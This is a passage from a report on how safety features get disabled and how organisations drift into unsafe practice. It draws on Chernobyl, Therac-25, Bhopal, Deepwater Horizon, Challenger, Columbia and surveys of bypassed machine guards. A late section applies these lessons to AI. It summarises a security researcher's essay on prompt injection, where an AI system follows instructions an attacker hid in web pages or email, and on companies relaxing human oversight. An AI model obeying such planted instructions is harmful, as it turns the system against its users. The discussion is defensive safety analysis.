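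Four months later in Vienna, Soviet experts told the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that they blamed an unlikely combination of rule violations by the staff. INSAG found this plausible and emphasised it in its first report, INSAG-1, which the IAEA published as the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Western nuclear professionals also endorsed the emphasis on human error, while assuring the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

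The group revised its view six years later, after two Soviet committees had re-examined the evidence. Its second report, INSAG-7, published as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), drew attention to two features of the reactor. The first was that, in the reactor's state that night, more steam in the core sped up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. The second was a fault in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When the rod was fully raised, water filled the bottom of its channel. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water aside, and because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and for the first part of that time an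 emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction.

This discovery changed the answer to which of the disabled protections had mattered.

| What the operators did | Position in 1986 | Position in 1992 | Effect on the accident, as judged in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had | None |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | A shutdown here would have saved the reactor | Allowed, and required at low power | A shutdown here might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
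| Disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | One of three protections out of action | Not disabled: they had failed to reset one of its two levels, and the other still worked | None |
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | Not forbidden, though it should have been | Helped to make the reactor unstable |
| Raised too many control rods | A violation | A violation | More serious than the group had thought |

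The operators probably changed the time of the explosion by less than a minute when they blocked the turbine shutdown, because it would have dropped the same faulty rods into the same unstable core. In 1986, however, the shutdown looked like the safeguard that would have prevented the disaster. That difference shows most clearly why the test is needed.

Raising too many rods did matter, because it made the reactor more sensitive to steam and left the rods where lowering them was most dangerous. The operators broke a rule by doing it, but they probably did not know how far they had gone, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to work through its measurements, and became unreliable during the test. They thought the rule kept enough rods available to even out the power across the core, and nobody had told them that it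 also affected whether the reactor could be shut down safely. HSE's warning that investigators often mistake an error for a violation applies here.

INSAG still held the Chernobyl operators partly responsible. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but the power fell to 30 for reasons that remain unclear, and the staff could raise it only to 200. They changed the plan on the spot and continued the test. They had also left the emergency cooling isolated for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, which was not part of the test. This did not affect the accident, but INSAG took it as a sign that the plant treated protection lightly. The design let operators bypass some automatic shutdowns simply by connecting a wire between two terminals, and the procedures sometimes allowed it. After the accident, Soviet engineers introduced a two-key system for bypasses and a rule against bypassing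 the emergency protection while the reactor was at power.

The reactor's designers had less excuse. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. Most people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Soviet experts did not mention the fault in Vienna in 1986 and acknowledged it only the following year. INSAG-1 was therefore wrong partly because it relied on the account of an interested party. It had warned that such a hurried report was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

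INSAG-7's conclusions may not be final either. INSAG thought that the insertion of the rods was probably decisive, but accepted that nobody may ever know for certain. It argued that this hardly mattered, because a fault that could have caused the accident should not have existed. That position is sensible for repairing the remaining reactors, but less satisfactory for establishing what a particular safeguard would have done. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed INSAG's account of how the cooling water behaved in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995). A Soviet court had convicted him for his role in the accident, so he had a strong interest in blaming the design, but he also knew the plant far better than most of his critics.

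A European Nuclear Society fact file, posted for a conference in 2006, still gave the earlier explanation that the Chernobyl accident happened because the crew switched off safety systems to carry out a test. By April 2026, the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* put the flawed design first and the inadequately trained staff second, which is closer to INSAG's 1992 conclusion.

### Therac-25

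The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. No official body investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to one of her books. Leveson and Turner assembled the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from public documents. It is very detailed about what happened in the hospitals but less so about how the manufacturer wrote and checked the software.

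The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much more intense electron beam at a metal target, which stood between the beam and the patient. If the intense beam came on without the target in place, the patient received perhaps a hundred times the intended dose. The manufacturer's previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that made this impossible. The company left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check that everything was in position.

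The Therac-25's designers removed the hardware safeguard before any operator used the machine. They had some reason to trust the software, because parts of it came from earlier models that had treated patients for years without a known overdose. Paying for hardware that did the same job seemed wasteful. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the company's first safety analysis did not cover the software, although safety now depended almost entirely on it.

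The software contained a race condition, an error that appears only when two things happen in a particular order or within a particular time. An operator might type "X" for X-rays by mistake and quickly change it to "E" for electrons. If she finished within about eight seconds, the screen showed the correction but part of the machine was still set up for X-rays. The error appeared once operators had become good at the job, because new operators typed too slowly to trigger it.

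Operators had learned to ignore the machine's warnings. When it detected a problem, it often paused and displayed "malfunction" with a number, which the manual did not explain. The operator could press the P key to proceed. These pauses were common and usually harmless, and the machine often reported that the patient had received too little radiation, so pressing the key seemed the obvious way to finish the treatment. One therapist reported about 40 such messages on some days.

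Heeding the error messages would have helped some patients more than others. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the patient had already received one overdose when "Malfunction 54" appeared. The display suggested an underdose, and the operator pressed P to proceed. Because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, she did not know that the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up. The beam hit him again. A more cautious operator or a working intercom would have spared him only the second exposure. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer, the screen repeatedly indicated that the machine had given no dose, and the operator pressed the key to proceed four times. Stopping after the first pause would probably have reduced that patient's injury.

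The answer for the missing hardware interlocks is much firmer, because the older machine provides a comparison. Leveson and Turner describe how a physicist in Chicago, who had heard about the overdoses, looked into why students kept blowing fuses on a Therac-20 and found the same error in its software. The Therac-20's independent hardware stopped the beam, so the error was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, but this is as close to a controlled test as an accident investigation is likely to get. It also shows that the interlocks were partly responsible for the good record that made them look unnecessary.

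Leveson and Turner caution that the case is unusual because it involved coding errors. Most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in what designers asked the software to do, as with the Mars Polar Lander. The lesson about independent protection applies to both kinds of error. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson remarks that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still fit. Such a backup can fail from the same cause as the system it is supposed to protect.

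### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. The reaction ran out of control, and gas escaped and drifted over the city. A year later, Weisman's *New York Times* report *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility* gave the toll as at least 2,000 dead and 200,000 injured. Later estimates of the deaths are considerably higher.

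Few of the plant's layers of protection were available. Refrigeration was supposed to keep the liquid at about 0°C so that any reaction would be slow, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare tower to burn it. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page published by campaigners for the victims, reproduces extracts from Union Carbide's own investigation. According to these extracts, the refrigeration had been out of operation since June, the scrubber had been on standby since 23 October, and the flare was out of service for maintenance. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reported that company spokesmen also admitted that an alarm was broken.

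Some of these outages are easier to understand than others. A flare tower needs maintenance at some point. The staff put the scrubber on standby after they had stopped producing methyl isocyanate, when the plant may have seemed to need less protection, but about 85 tonnes of the chemical were still in storage. The refrigeration had been turned off four months earlier, at the height of summer in India, and critics usually attribute that decision to saving money.

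The plant's managers had also cited its safety equipment in response to complaints. In March 1983 a local lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, served a legal notice on the company about the danger to workers and neighbours. The works manager replied that the allegations were baseless and pointed to the plant's sophisticated safety devices, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide 06*. He may have believed this, and it may have been a fair description of the plant at the time, but twenty months later much of that equipment was off.

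There is strong reason to think that the refrigeration would have helped. The tank was at 15 to 20°C, and Union Carbide's own investigators wrote, against the company's interest, that a lower temperature would have slowed the reaction and "considerably extended the time available for corrective action", as quoted in *UCC's Report*. This does not show that the staff would have used the extra time well. The case for the scrubber and the flare is weaker. Company spokesmen conceded that the systems that were out of action could have prevented the release or at least reduced it. But how much gas a scrubber or flare can handle depends on its size, and equipment meant for leaks during ordinary production might not cope with a tank that is boiling over.

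Union Carbide also claimed that someone had put the water in deliberately. Kalelkar (1988), in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, argued that a disgruntled employee had connected a hose directly to the tank. The main alternative theory is that water leaked in while workers were washing out pipes. IChemE, the professional institution for chemical engineers, summarises the objections to that theory: the water pressure was too low, closed valves were in the way, and investigators who drilled into the connecting pipe two months later found no water at its lowest point. Each objection has a possible answer. Nobody knows exactly which valves were open, and the violent reaction could have cleared the pipe, or the water could have escaped through leaking joints. IChemE also notes that Union Carbide commissioned the report behind the sabotage theory.

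Indian officials were angry at the suggestion of sabotage. *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported a statement to a commission of inquiry in which government lawyers for the state of Madhya Pradesh blamed Union Carbide for everything and accused it of storing dangerously large quantities of the gas. The Indian government had its own interest, since it was preparing a case against the company. A lawyer for the plant's former production manager was still claiming sabotage before a Bhopal court in 2016, according to Singh (2016) in *India*. A writer in the Journal of Petroleum Technology concluded that the whole truth will never come out because people with vested interests interfered with the investigation.

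Sabotage is outside the subject of this report. Even if Union Carbide is right about how the water got in, it would still have to explain why the protection was off. Refrigeration slows the reaction whether the water comes from a saboteur's hose or a badly sealed pipe, and a designer would want the scrubber and flare ready in either case.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 men. Three months later the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been "inhibited". According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), the system was still checking for fire and for explosive and toxic gases, and sending its readings to a computer, but the sirens and lights would not come on automatically.

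Williams had noticed this about a year before the accident and asked why. He testified that the rig's managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning from false ...", as quoted in Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010). He said he reported the setting to his supervisors, who told him the orders were to leave it, according to a *Washington Post* account reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

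The managers' reason was understandable. People who work long shifts on a drilling rig need sleep, and a tired crew is dangerous too. A crew repeatedly woken by false alarms may also stop getting up when the alarm sounds. The managers' solution left the sensors working, but someone on watch now had to notice the reading, believe it, and decide to wake everybody. In an emergency, that person would have other things to do.

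Transocean replied that the setting "was not a safety oversight or done as a matter of convenience". The World Socialist Web Site (2010), which quoted the statement and has no sympathy for oil companies, called it hardly believable. Having a trained officer check a reading before sounding a general alarm can be defended, especially if false alarms are common, but the defence would need evidence that someone was always watching and knew when to act.

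Transocean also produced part of an inspection report from that April and statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms. The statements do not necessarily contradict Williams, who recalled numerous alarms on the panels near him and said only that he never heard the general alarm. Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill* reported that workers had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers instead.

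Williams thought that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. An alarm could not have stopped the gas coming up the well, but it might have given people time to get away or to shut down machinery that could ignite the gas. Williams remembered hearing an engine race just before the explosions, which suggests that gas may already have been reaching it. The *Washington Post* described the system as designed to warn the crew and also to keep gas away from sources of ignition. If the inhibited setting affected that second function, the setting is much more likely to have mattered. If it silenced only the sirens, the benefit of leaving them on depends on how many minutes of warning they would have given and where the 11 men were.

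The evidence for this case is also thinner than for Three Mile Island, because it rests mainly on testimony one man gave while his employer was facing lawsuits. A law professor quoted in PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion technician says* said that a plaintiff who can point to something the company failed to do can draw on a common belief that any bad outcome must have been preventable. Because this hindsight bias can help plaintiffs, they have a reason to overstate how much the alarm mattered, and the company has a reason to understate it.

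### The days when nothing happened

Accident investigation reports are the best evidence of how safety features come to be undermined. Without the Three Mile Island inquiry, it would be hard to guess that an accurate gauge and a sensible rule could lead a trained operator to turn off the water that was saving the reactor. The reports also show that the people involved usually had reasons that a colleague would have accepted at the time.

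Accident investigations are poor evidence of how dangerous a shortcut is. The alarm on the Deepwater Horizon had been inhibited for about a year before the explosion. The refrigeration at Bhopal had been off for five months before the leak. Therac-25 operators pressed the P key on many days without harming a patient. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often people on other rigs and in other plants and clinics did the same thing, and investigators of a single disaster have no reason to find out. Perrow made this complaint about accident investigations in general.

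Davis-Besse is a rare exception, a harmless case that was investigated. Investigators know of two occasions when operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors cut back the emergency water while a relief valve was stuck open, and only one of them wrecked a reactor. We can't work out from these two cases how often the error leads to disaster, because the harmless one is on record only because the manufacturer and the regulator happened to look into it, and there may have been others that nobody examined.

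Such risks can sometimes be estimated in advance by a different method. In 1974 an official study calculated the chances of various reactor accidents from the failure rates of equipment and people. By 1979 American nuclear plants had operated for a combined total of more than 400 years, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected in that time. Hindsight could not have influenced the figures, which predated the accident, but the NRC had made no systematic use of them.

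*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, argues that such disasters are seldom freak events, because people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act. The memo about Davis-Besse and the discovery at Ignalina support this argument. However, warnings raise the same difficulty as shortcuts. The NRC had no good system for analysing the many reports that utilities sent it. An investigator who already knows how an accident happened can easily pick out the report that predicted it, but the officials who received the reports had to choose among them without knowing which accident would happen. Accident inquiries also do not count the warnings about accidents that never happened.

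## Histories of how organisations came to accept unsafe practice

Accident investigators can record that a safeguard was off for months, as at Bhopal and on the Deepwater Horizon, but they usually say less about how people came to accept this. Some sociologists and safety researchers have studied that question by following decisions forward over months or years, where possible using records that people wrote before they knew the outcome.

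### Why work moves towards the limit

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). During several decades of work on industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory, he had often found that people adapted to a local improvement in ways that cancelled it out.

In Rasmussen's model, three boundaries limit how a job can be done. Beyond the first, the company fails financially. Beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable. Beyond the third, people lose control of the work and may have an accident. Instructions never settle every detail, so workers have some freedom within these boundaries and try small variations from day to day. Managers want the work done more cheaply, and workers look for the way that takes least effort. Over time, both pressures move the work towards the third boundary.

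Written rules do little to stop this. Rule writers usually consider one task at a time, while workers have several under way at once. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can strike by following all their rules. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everybody normally did.

In a system with several layers of protection, a dangerous shortcut usually produces no warning that might lead people to give it up, because the other layers still work. Suppose that a dangerous fault arises ten times a year in a plant with three independent checks, each of which misses one fault in ten. One fault in 1,000 gets past all three, so the plant can expect an accident every 100 years. If one department stops doing its check, the plant can expect an accident every ten years, but its chance of getting through a given year without one only falls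 from 99% to about 90%. A manager can hardly tell from one year without an accident whether all three checks are being done.

If another department drops its check too, the expected rate becomes one accident a year. Each department may know only about its own shortcut, which did little harm while the other checks were in place. Rasmussen argues that how far one person can safely relax precautions depends on what people elsewhere have already done.

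His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. He traced the accident to decisions made in several departments and companies. The ferry had become less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and too many passengers were allowed aboard. Managers had also moved the ship to a route with a different berth, where the crew had to change the docking procedure, and were pressing the crew for time. The people making these decisions were trying to save money or time in their own part of the business, and none of them could easily see the whole operation.

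Rasmussen concluded that if an extra safety measure had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, something else would very likely have triggered it later. A single accident cannot confirm this. The Therac-20 is evidence against it as a general rule, because its hardware interlocks protected patients from a software error that nobody had noticed.

### What an added safeguard changes

According to this model, a new safeguard moves the accident boundary further away but leaves the pressures unchanged, so working practice shifts towards the new boundary. Rasmussen cites studies of anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths in which people's adaptation offset the added safety. He thought people respond to how the task feels as they get close to losing control, rather than trying to keep some abstract level of risk constant, as some theories of risk compensation claim they do.

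People can even end up less safe than before if they have little chance to recover once things start to go wrong. For example, a tyre that grips at higher speeds but then loses grip suddenly may be worse than one that starts to slide early and gives the driver time to slow down.

Rasmussen also doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem. A campaign counters the pressure to save money and effort, but only as long as someone keeps it up. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it, which he argued might be safer than demanding a large margin that people will use up in unpredictable ways. In the abstract of another paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he explains that managers in a competitive business never stop adapting and optimising, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

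This advice works only if somebody can find the boundary. Rasmussen thought engineers could find it for well-understood plants with several technical defences, but he called it an open research problem for less structured work. His model also has a weakness as a theory, because it predicts which way work will move but not how fast. A company that has gone decades without an accident therefore does not refute it.

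### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. A joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joint.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident learned that NASA had kept flying despite repeated damage to the O-rings, and that the agency was under pressure to keep to its schedule. It also learned that, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. Most people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly taken the risk and broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

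The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with some of the same assumptions. She then studied original NASA documents and the commission's interviews at the National Archives, did her own interviews, and published the full study as a book in 1996. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary for wildland firefighters, Vaughan (1997) admits that many of her most important assumptions were mistaken.

In Vaughan's account, the critical decision was the first one to accept damage to the O-rings. The engineers had expected none, but when they found some after a flight, they analysed it and concluded that the backup ring would hold if the primary failed. Later reviews started from that decision, and the engineers gradually accepted more damage, with each step seeming routine to them. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal what it once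 treated as a warning.

Later evidence was easy to misread. Engineers would find a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and correct it. Several flights then returned undamaged, which suggested that the problem was solved. Engineers also used a heat-resistant putty as an additional sealant, and the shuttle kept returning (Hond, 2025, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three nights of about 20°F on the launch pad and came back with the worst O-ring damage so far. The engineers suspected the cold but had no proof, since many other things had also damaged the rings. They thought Florida was unlikely to have another such run of cold nights. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told Vaughan there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

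By mid-1985, the O-rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had introduced a procedure to make sure that the rings sat in the right position. The procedure made erosion more likely, but they thought a properly placed backup ring mattered more than some wear. When the erosion matched their predictions, they were reassured, because they took this as evidence that they understood the joint.

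For years before the backup ring failed, engineers had accepted damage to the primary ring because the backup was there. Rasmussen's model explains how a backup can hide the effects of a shortcut. At NASA, engineers could see the damage after every flight, but the backup made it look harmless.

### Engineers who followed the rules

Vaughan also found that this could happen without anyone taking shortcuts, and that the rules were part of the problem. She concluded that NASA's managers had followed every rule on launch decisions, both in the years when they accepted damage and on the night before the launch.

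NASA's engineering tradition required launch decisions to rest on rigorous numerical analysis, not an engineer's hunch. As long as the data showed the boosters were safe to fly, engineers could not interrupt the schedule for tests to find out why the boosters' O-rings were eroding. The schedule mattered because NASA had persuaded Congress to support the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle operational, which ruled out further developmental testing. Engineers also had to process paperwork on 60 million components for each launch, and they believed that by completing every procedure they had done everything possible for safety.

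The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold in a two-hour teleconference. Thiokol's engineers had never before recommended against a launch so late. The engineers who objected had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged rings, so they were arguing against their own earlier analyses. Some of their colleagues favoured launching, and all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis behind the objection was flawed.

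Vaughan's best evidence that the managers thought the launch was safe is that they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F. This is persuasive, although managers who want to keep to a schedule may also talk themselves out of their doubts. Unlike Vaughan, the commission believed managers had broken rules about passing the objection up the hierarchy. If Vaughan is right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have saved the crew.

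### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth. Soon after its launch 16 days earlier, a large piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the damaged area and melted the wing's structure.

Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recounts what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly classified this as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis. While Columbia was in orbit, worried engineers asked for satellite pictures to assess the damage. Managers refused, having decided without adequate data that repairs to the wing could wait until after landing.

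The history of foam strikes on Columbia largely repeated that of the O-rings on Challenger, including the engineers' late and unsuccessful attempt to raise the alarm. Vaughan thought the political and organisational causes were the same too. The Columbia board's report supports her theory, but not independently, because the board had called her to testify and then hired her, and her curriculum vitae lists her as the author of chapter 8.

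Better evidence came from NASA before Vaughan joined the inquiry. The day after the accident, the shuttle programme manager acknowledged that foam had repeatedly hit the wings on earlier launches and said, "We were comfortable with it." At the end of her 1996 book, Vaughan had also predicted another accident because she thought the organisational causes of the first remained. Her prediction gives the theory some support, but the shuttle was so dangerous that many people could have predicted the same thing for other reasons.

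### The Black Hawk shootdown

*Friendly Fire* (2000), by Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organisations, examines how two American Black Hawk helicopters were shot down over northern Iraq in 1994. Twenty-six people died, even though a radar plane was controlling the airspace. Practice had changed without anyone reviewing the changes as a whole, whereas at NASA a group of engineers met regularly and approved each step.

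Written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered it. Helicopter crews often needed to start earlier, and this had become normal. They were also supposed to change their radio frequency and identification code on entering the zone, but they kept the ones they used outside. The fighter pilots therefore did not expect friendly helicopters, could not hear them on the radio, and did not get the expected reply when they checked electronically. The last safeguard was visual identification, and the pilots misidentified the helicopters.

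Snook called this practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the rules to suit its own work. On most days the units had little to do with one another, so the differences did not matter. When they suddenly had to coordinate, each assumed the others were following the written rules. This matches Rasmussen's claim that one person's safety margin depends on shortcuts taken elsewhere. Snook's account adds that a system can be loosely coupled while people adapt to it, then tightly coupled when units with different adaptations have to work together.

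### Drift that does not end in disaster

Histories like these can show how people's reasoning changed, which accident statistics cannot. Vaughan's is especially persuasive because the records contradicted what she had expected to find. Such histories are rare, partly because few organisations leave enough evidence. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the extent of NASA's records had given her a first opportunity to study how an organisation's culture affects its decisions. Much of that material was available only because the shuttle had exploded and a commission had investigated.

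These histories share a weakness with accident investigations, which is that researchers chose the cases because they ended badly. In the earlier example of a plant that drops one of its three checks, about 60 in every 100 such plants would go five years without an accident, and researchers would have little reason to study them. A researcher who studied only the other 40 could describe accurately how each one had drifted, but would probably overestimate how often drift leads to disaster.

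A fair comparison would need cases of drift that ended well. Each would need a written standard, a practice that moved away from it in steps, and an estimate of the danger that did not depend on whether an accident followed. Without such an estimate, people may call a change "drift" if it turns out badly and "experience" if it turns out well. Some rules are too strict, and an organisation that never relaxed them would be failing to learn. The harmless incident at Davis-Besse would not count as drift that ended well, because it was not a gradual change.

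NASA could provide a better comparison. Its engineers expected every shuttle to come back with damage, and before each flight they had to decide which remaining risks were acceptable. They had made a great many of these decisions by Columbia's last flight, the programme's 113th mission, and only two of the problems they accepted destroyed a shuttle. A researcher could trace how the limits for every accepted problem changed over time, then ask someone who didn't know the outcomes to pick out the most dangerous ones. If that person did not pick the O-rings and the foam, normalization of deviance would describe how NASA handled its problems in general without explaining why these two were fatal.

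High reliability researchers studied organisations that had avoided disaster, but they were looking for good habits rather than trying to measure how far practice had moved from the rules.

### Whether AI companies are drifting

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published the essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He was concerned about prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or other text it reads. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recommended the essay and asked whether anyone would care about the problem without prominent examples of attacks causing real economic harm.

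Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI systems act on text that nobody has checked. Because this usually goes well, they become less cautious or stop having a person oversee the system. In the passage Willison quotes, Rehberger writes that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The technical part of this argument does not depend on the shuttle. A company should not trust a model's output with consequential actions if the model does not reliably follow its instructions and an attacker can influence what it reads. The warning about quiet periods is also sound, and arguably applies more strongly to attacks than to mechanical faults, because an attacker may ignore a system until it controls something worth stealing. A year without attacks may therefore be weak evidence about the next year.

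To show that an AI company has relaxed its oversight over time, a researcher would need its original rules for human oversight, the later exceptions, and the reasons staff gave for them. Vaughan had comparable evidence for NASA, where engineers first expected no O-ring damage and then accepted more and more of it in successive reviews. A company that launched a product with little oversight may be reckless, but it has not drifted from a stricter standard. Until someone studies such records, Rehberger's comparison with NASA remains a plausible analogy.

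Kroll and colleagues compare AI development with industrial disasters more broadly. They describe six lessons they think AI developers have not learned, and match each with past disasters and current AI practice.

| Lesson | A past case they cite | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat benchmark results as proof of safety |
| Incentives override safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
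| Constant rush uses up margins | The submarine USS *Scorpion* | Companies race to release new models |
| Staff suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility to operators | Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

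Some of this rests on direct evidence. An American health-care model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and footage from inside the car showed that the safety driver was poorly placed to act as a backup. Kroll and colleagues also cite research in which people working on AI said their organisation's structure and incentives hindered their efforts to make it safer. These sources show poor judgement of risk, weak human backup and pressure on staff, but they do not show a company gradually accepting a danger it had once refused.

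When a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, the department changed the assumptions in its risk model so that the warning went away. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. This is good evidence that organisations do alter safety checks that give unwelcome results, though the bank was not developing AI.

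Most of the claims about AI in the table are general, and the original table names no company or study to support them. For instance, the claim that safety reviewers cannot veto a release may be true of only some developers. A researcher could check this by comparing companies' rules with what happened when a reviewer objected.

The historical cases are not settled enough to support the comparison. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl to illustrate three of their six lessons, and say the investigation found that the operators had not departed from procedure. But INSAG's 1992 report still treated the operators' raising too many control rods as a violation. On Challenger, Kroll and colleagues emphasise engineers whose warnings could not overcome pressure at NASA and its contractor. Vaughan's history is less reassuring for a company that hopes to be safe by listening to its engineers, because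 the engineers who objected the night before the launch had approved the earlier flights.

Their most practical example comes from how large technology companies keep online services running. Engineers set an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail in a given period. If failures exceed the limit, the team may have to delay new features. This is close to what Rasmussen recommended, because everyone can see the boundary and managers have agreed in advance to respect it. Managers can often still override the limit, but Kroll and colleagues explain that the system deliberately makes this burdensome and requires a review afterwards.

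An error budget works partly because engineers can measure failures continuously, and because customers leave when a service keeps going down. It is harder to apply to a rare catastrophe, which may happen without smaller failures to count beforehand. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a company's interests will not always favour safety, and argue that when they do not, someone outside the company, such as a regulator, must set the limit.

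## Surveys and records of bypassed guards and overridden alarms

A few researchers have tried to estimate how often people undermine safeguards when no disaster follows, either by surveying people who work with machines or by studying hospital computers' automatic records. The rates they report are high, but most of the surveys collected opinions, and the hospital records show what people did but not whether it was sensible.

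### Bypassed guards on machines

Germany's accident insurers listed 676,690 non-fatal accidents at machines between 1996 and 2000, but their statistics had no code for a bypassed guard. Their inspectors suspected that bypassing caused many of the worst injuries. Inspecting every firm was impractical because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 of them. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues therefore used two questionnaires for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), one short and general, the other about particular machines.

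The 940 people who completed the short questionnaire estimated, on average, that people had bypassed almost 37% of the protective devices on machines, either permanently or temporarily. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people from firms attending training courses. Safety specialists who worked in the firms gave an average estimate of just under a third.

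These figures are respondents' estimates, not counts. The questionnaire asked what percentage of guards were bypassed "in your opinion"; DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, reprints it with the study. Later writers have treated the answer as a measurement. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German commission on safety standards, reported that the study "has shown" a rate of around 37%. The average of 940 estimates may be close to the truth, but it will be too high if most people remember bypassed machines better than ordinary ones.

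The second questionnaire is better evidence of why people bypass guards. Inspectors collected 202 cases during routine visits, filling in the questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed machine or someone at the firm pointed one out. The operator or the firm's safety specialist usually helped them fill it in. Because every machine in the sample had a bypassed guard, the cases cannot show how common bypassing is, and they probably over-represent bypasses that are easy to see.

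According to the full DGUV report, a bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of bypasses needed no specially made or purchased tool. Most of the machines were fairly new. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key.

When the inspectors asked what operators gained from the bypass, 23% of the answers were about faster work, 12% about being able to see the process, and 8% about clearing faults more efficiently. The report's summary gives the figure for seeing the process as about a quarter. In about 9% of cases, the job could not be done with the guard working. For example, someone setting up a lathe may need to watch the tool meet the metal, which is impossible if opening the door stops the machine. Among machines whose guards people had bypassed for set-up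 or automatic running, 30 to 40% had no safe way of doing that work.

These are reasons for disabling a guard for a few minutes, but in 69% of cases, people who had bypassed a guard for a particular task did not restore it for automatic running. In those cases, a guard bypassed for a good reason during set-up left the operator unprotected for the rest of the shift.

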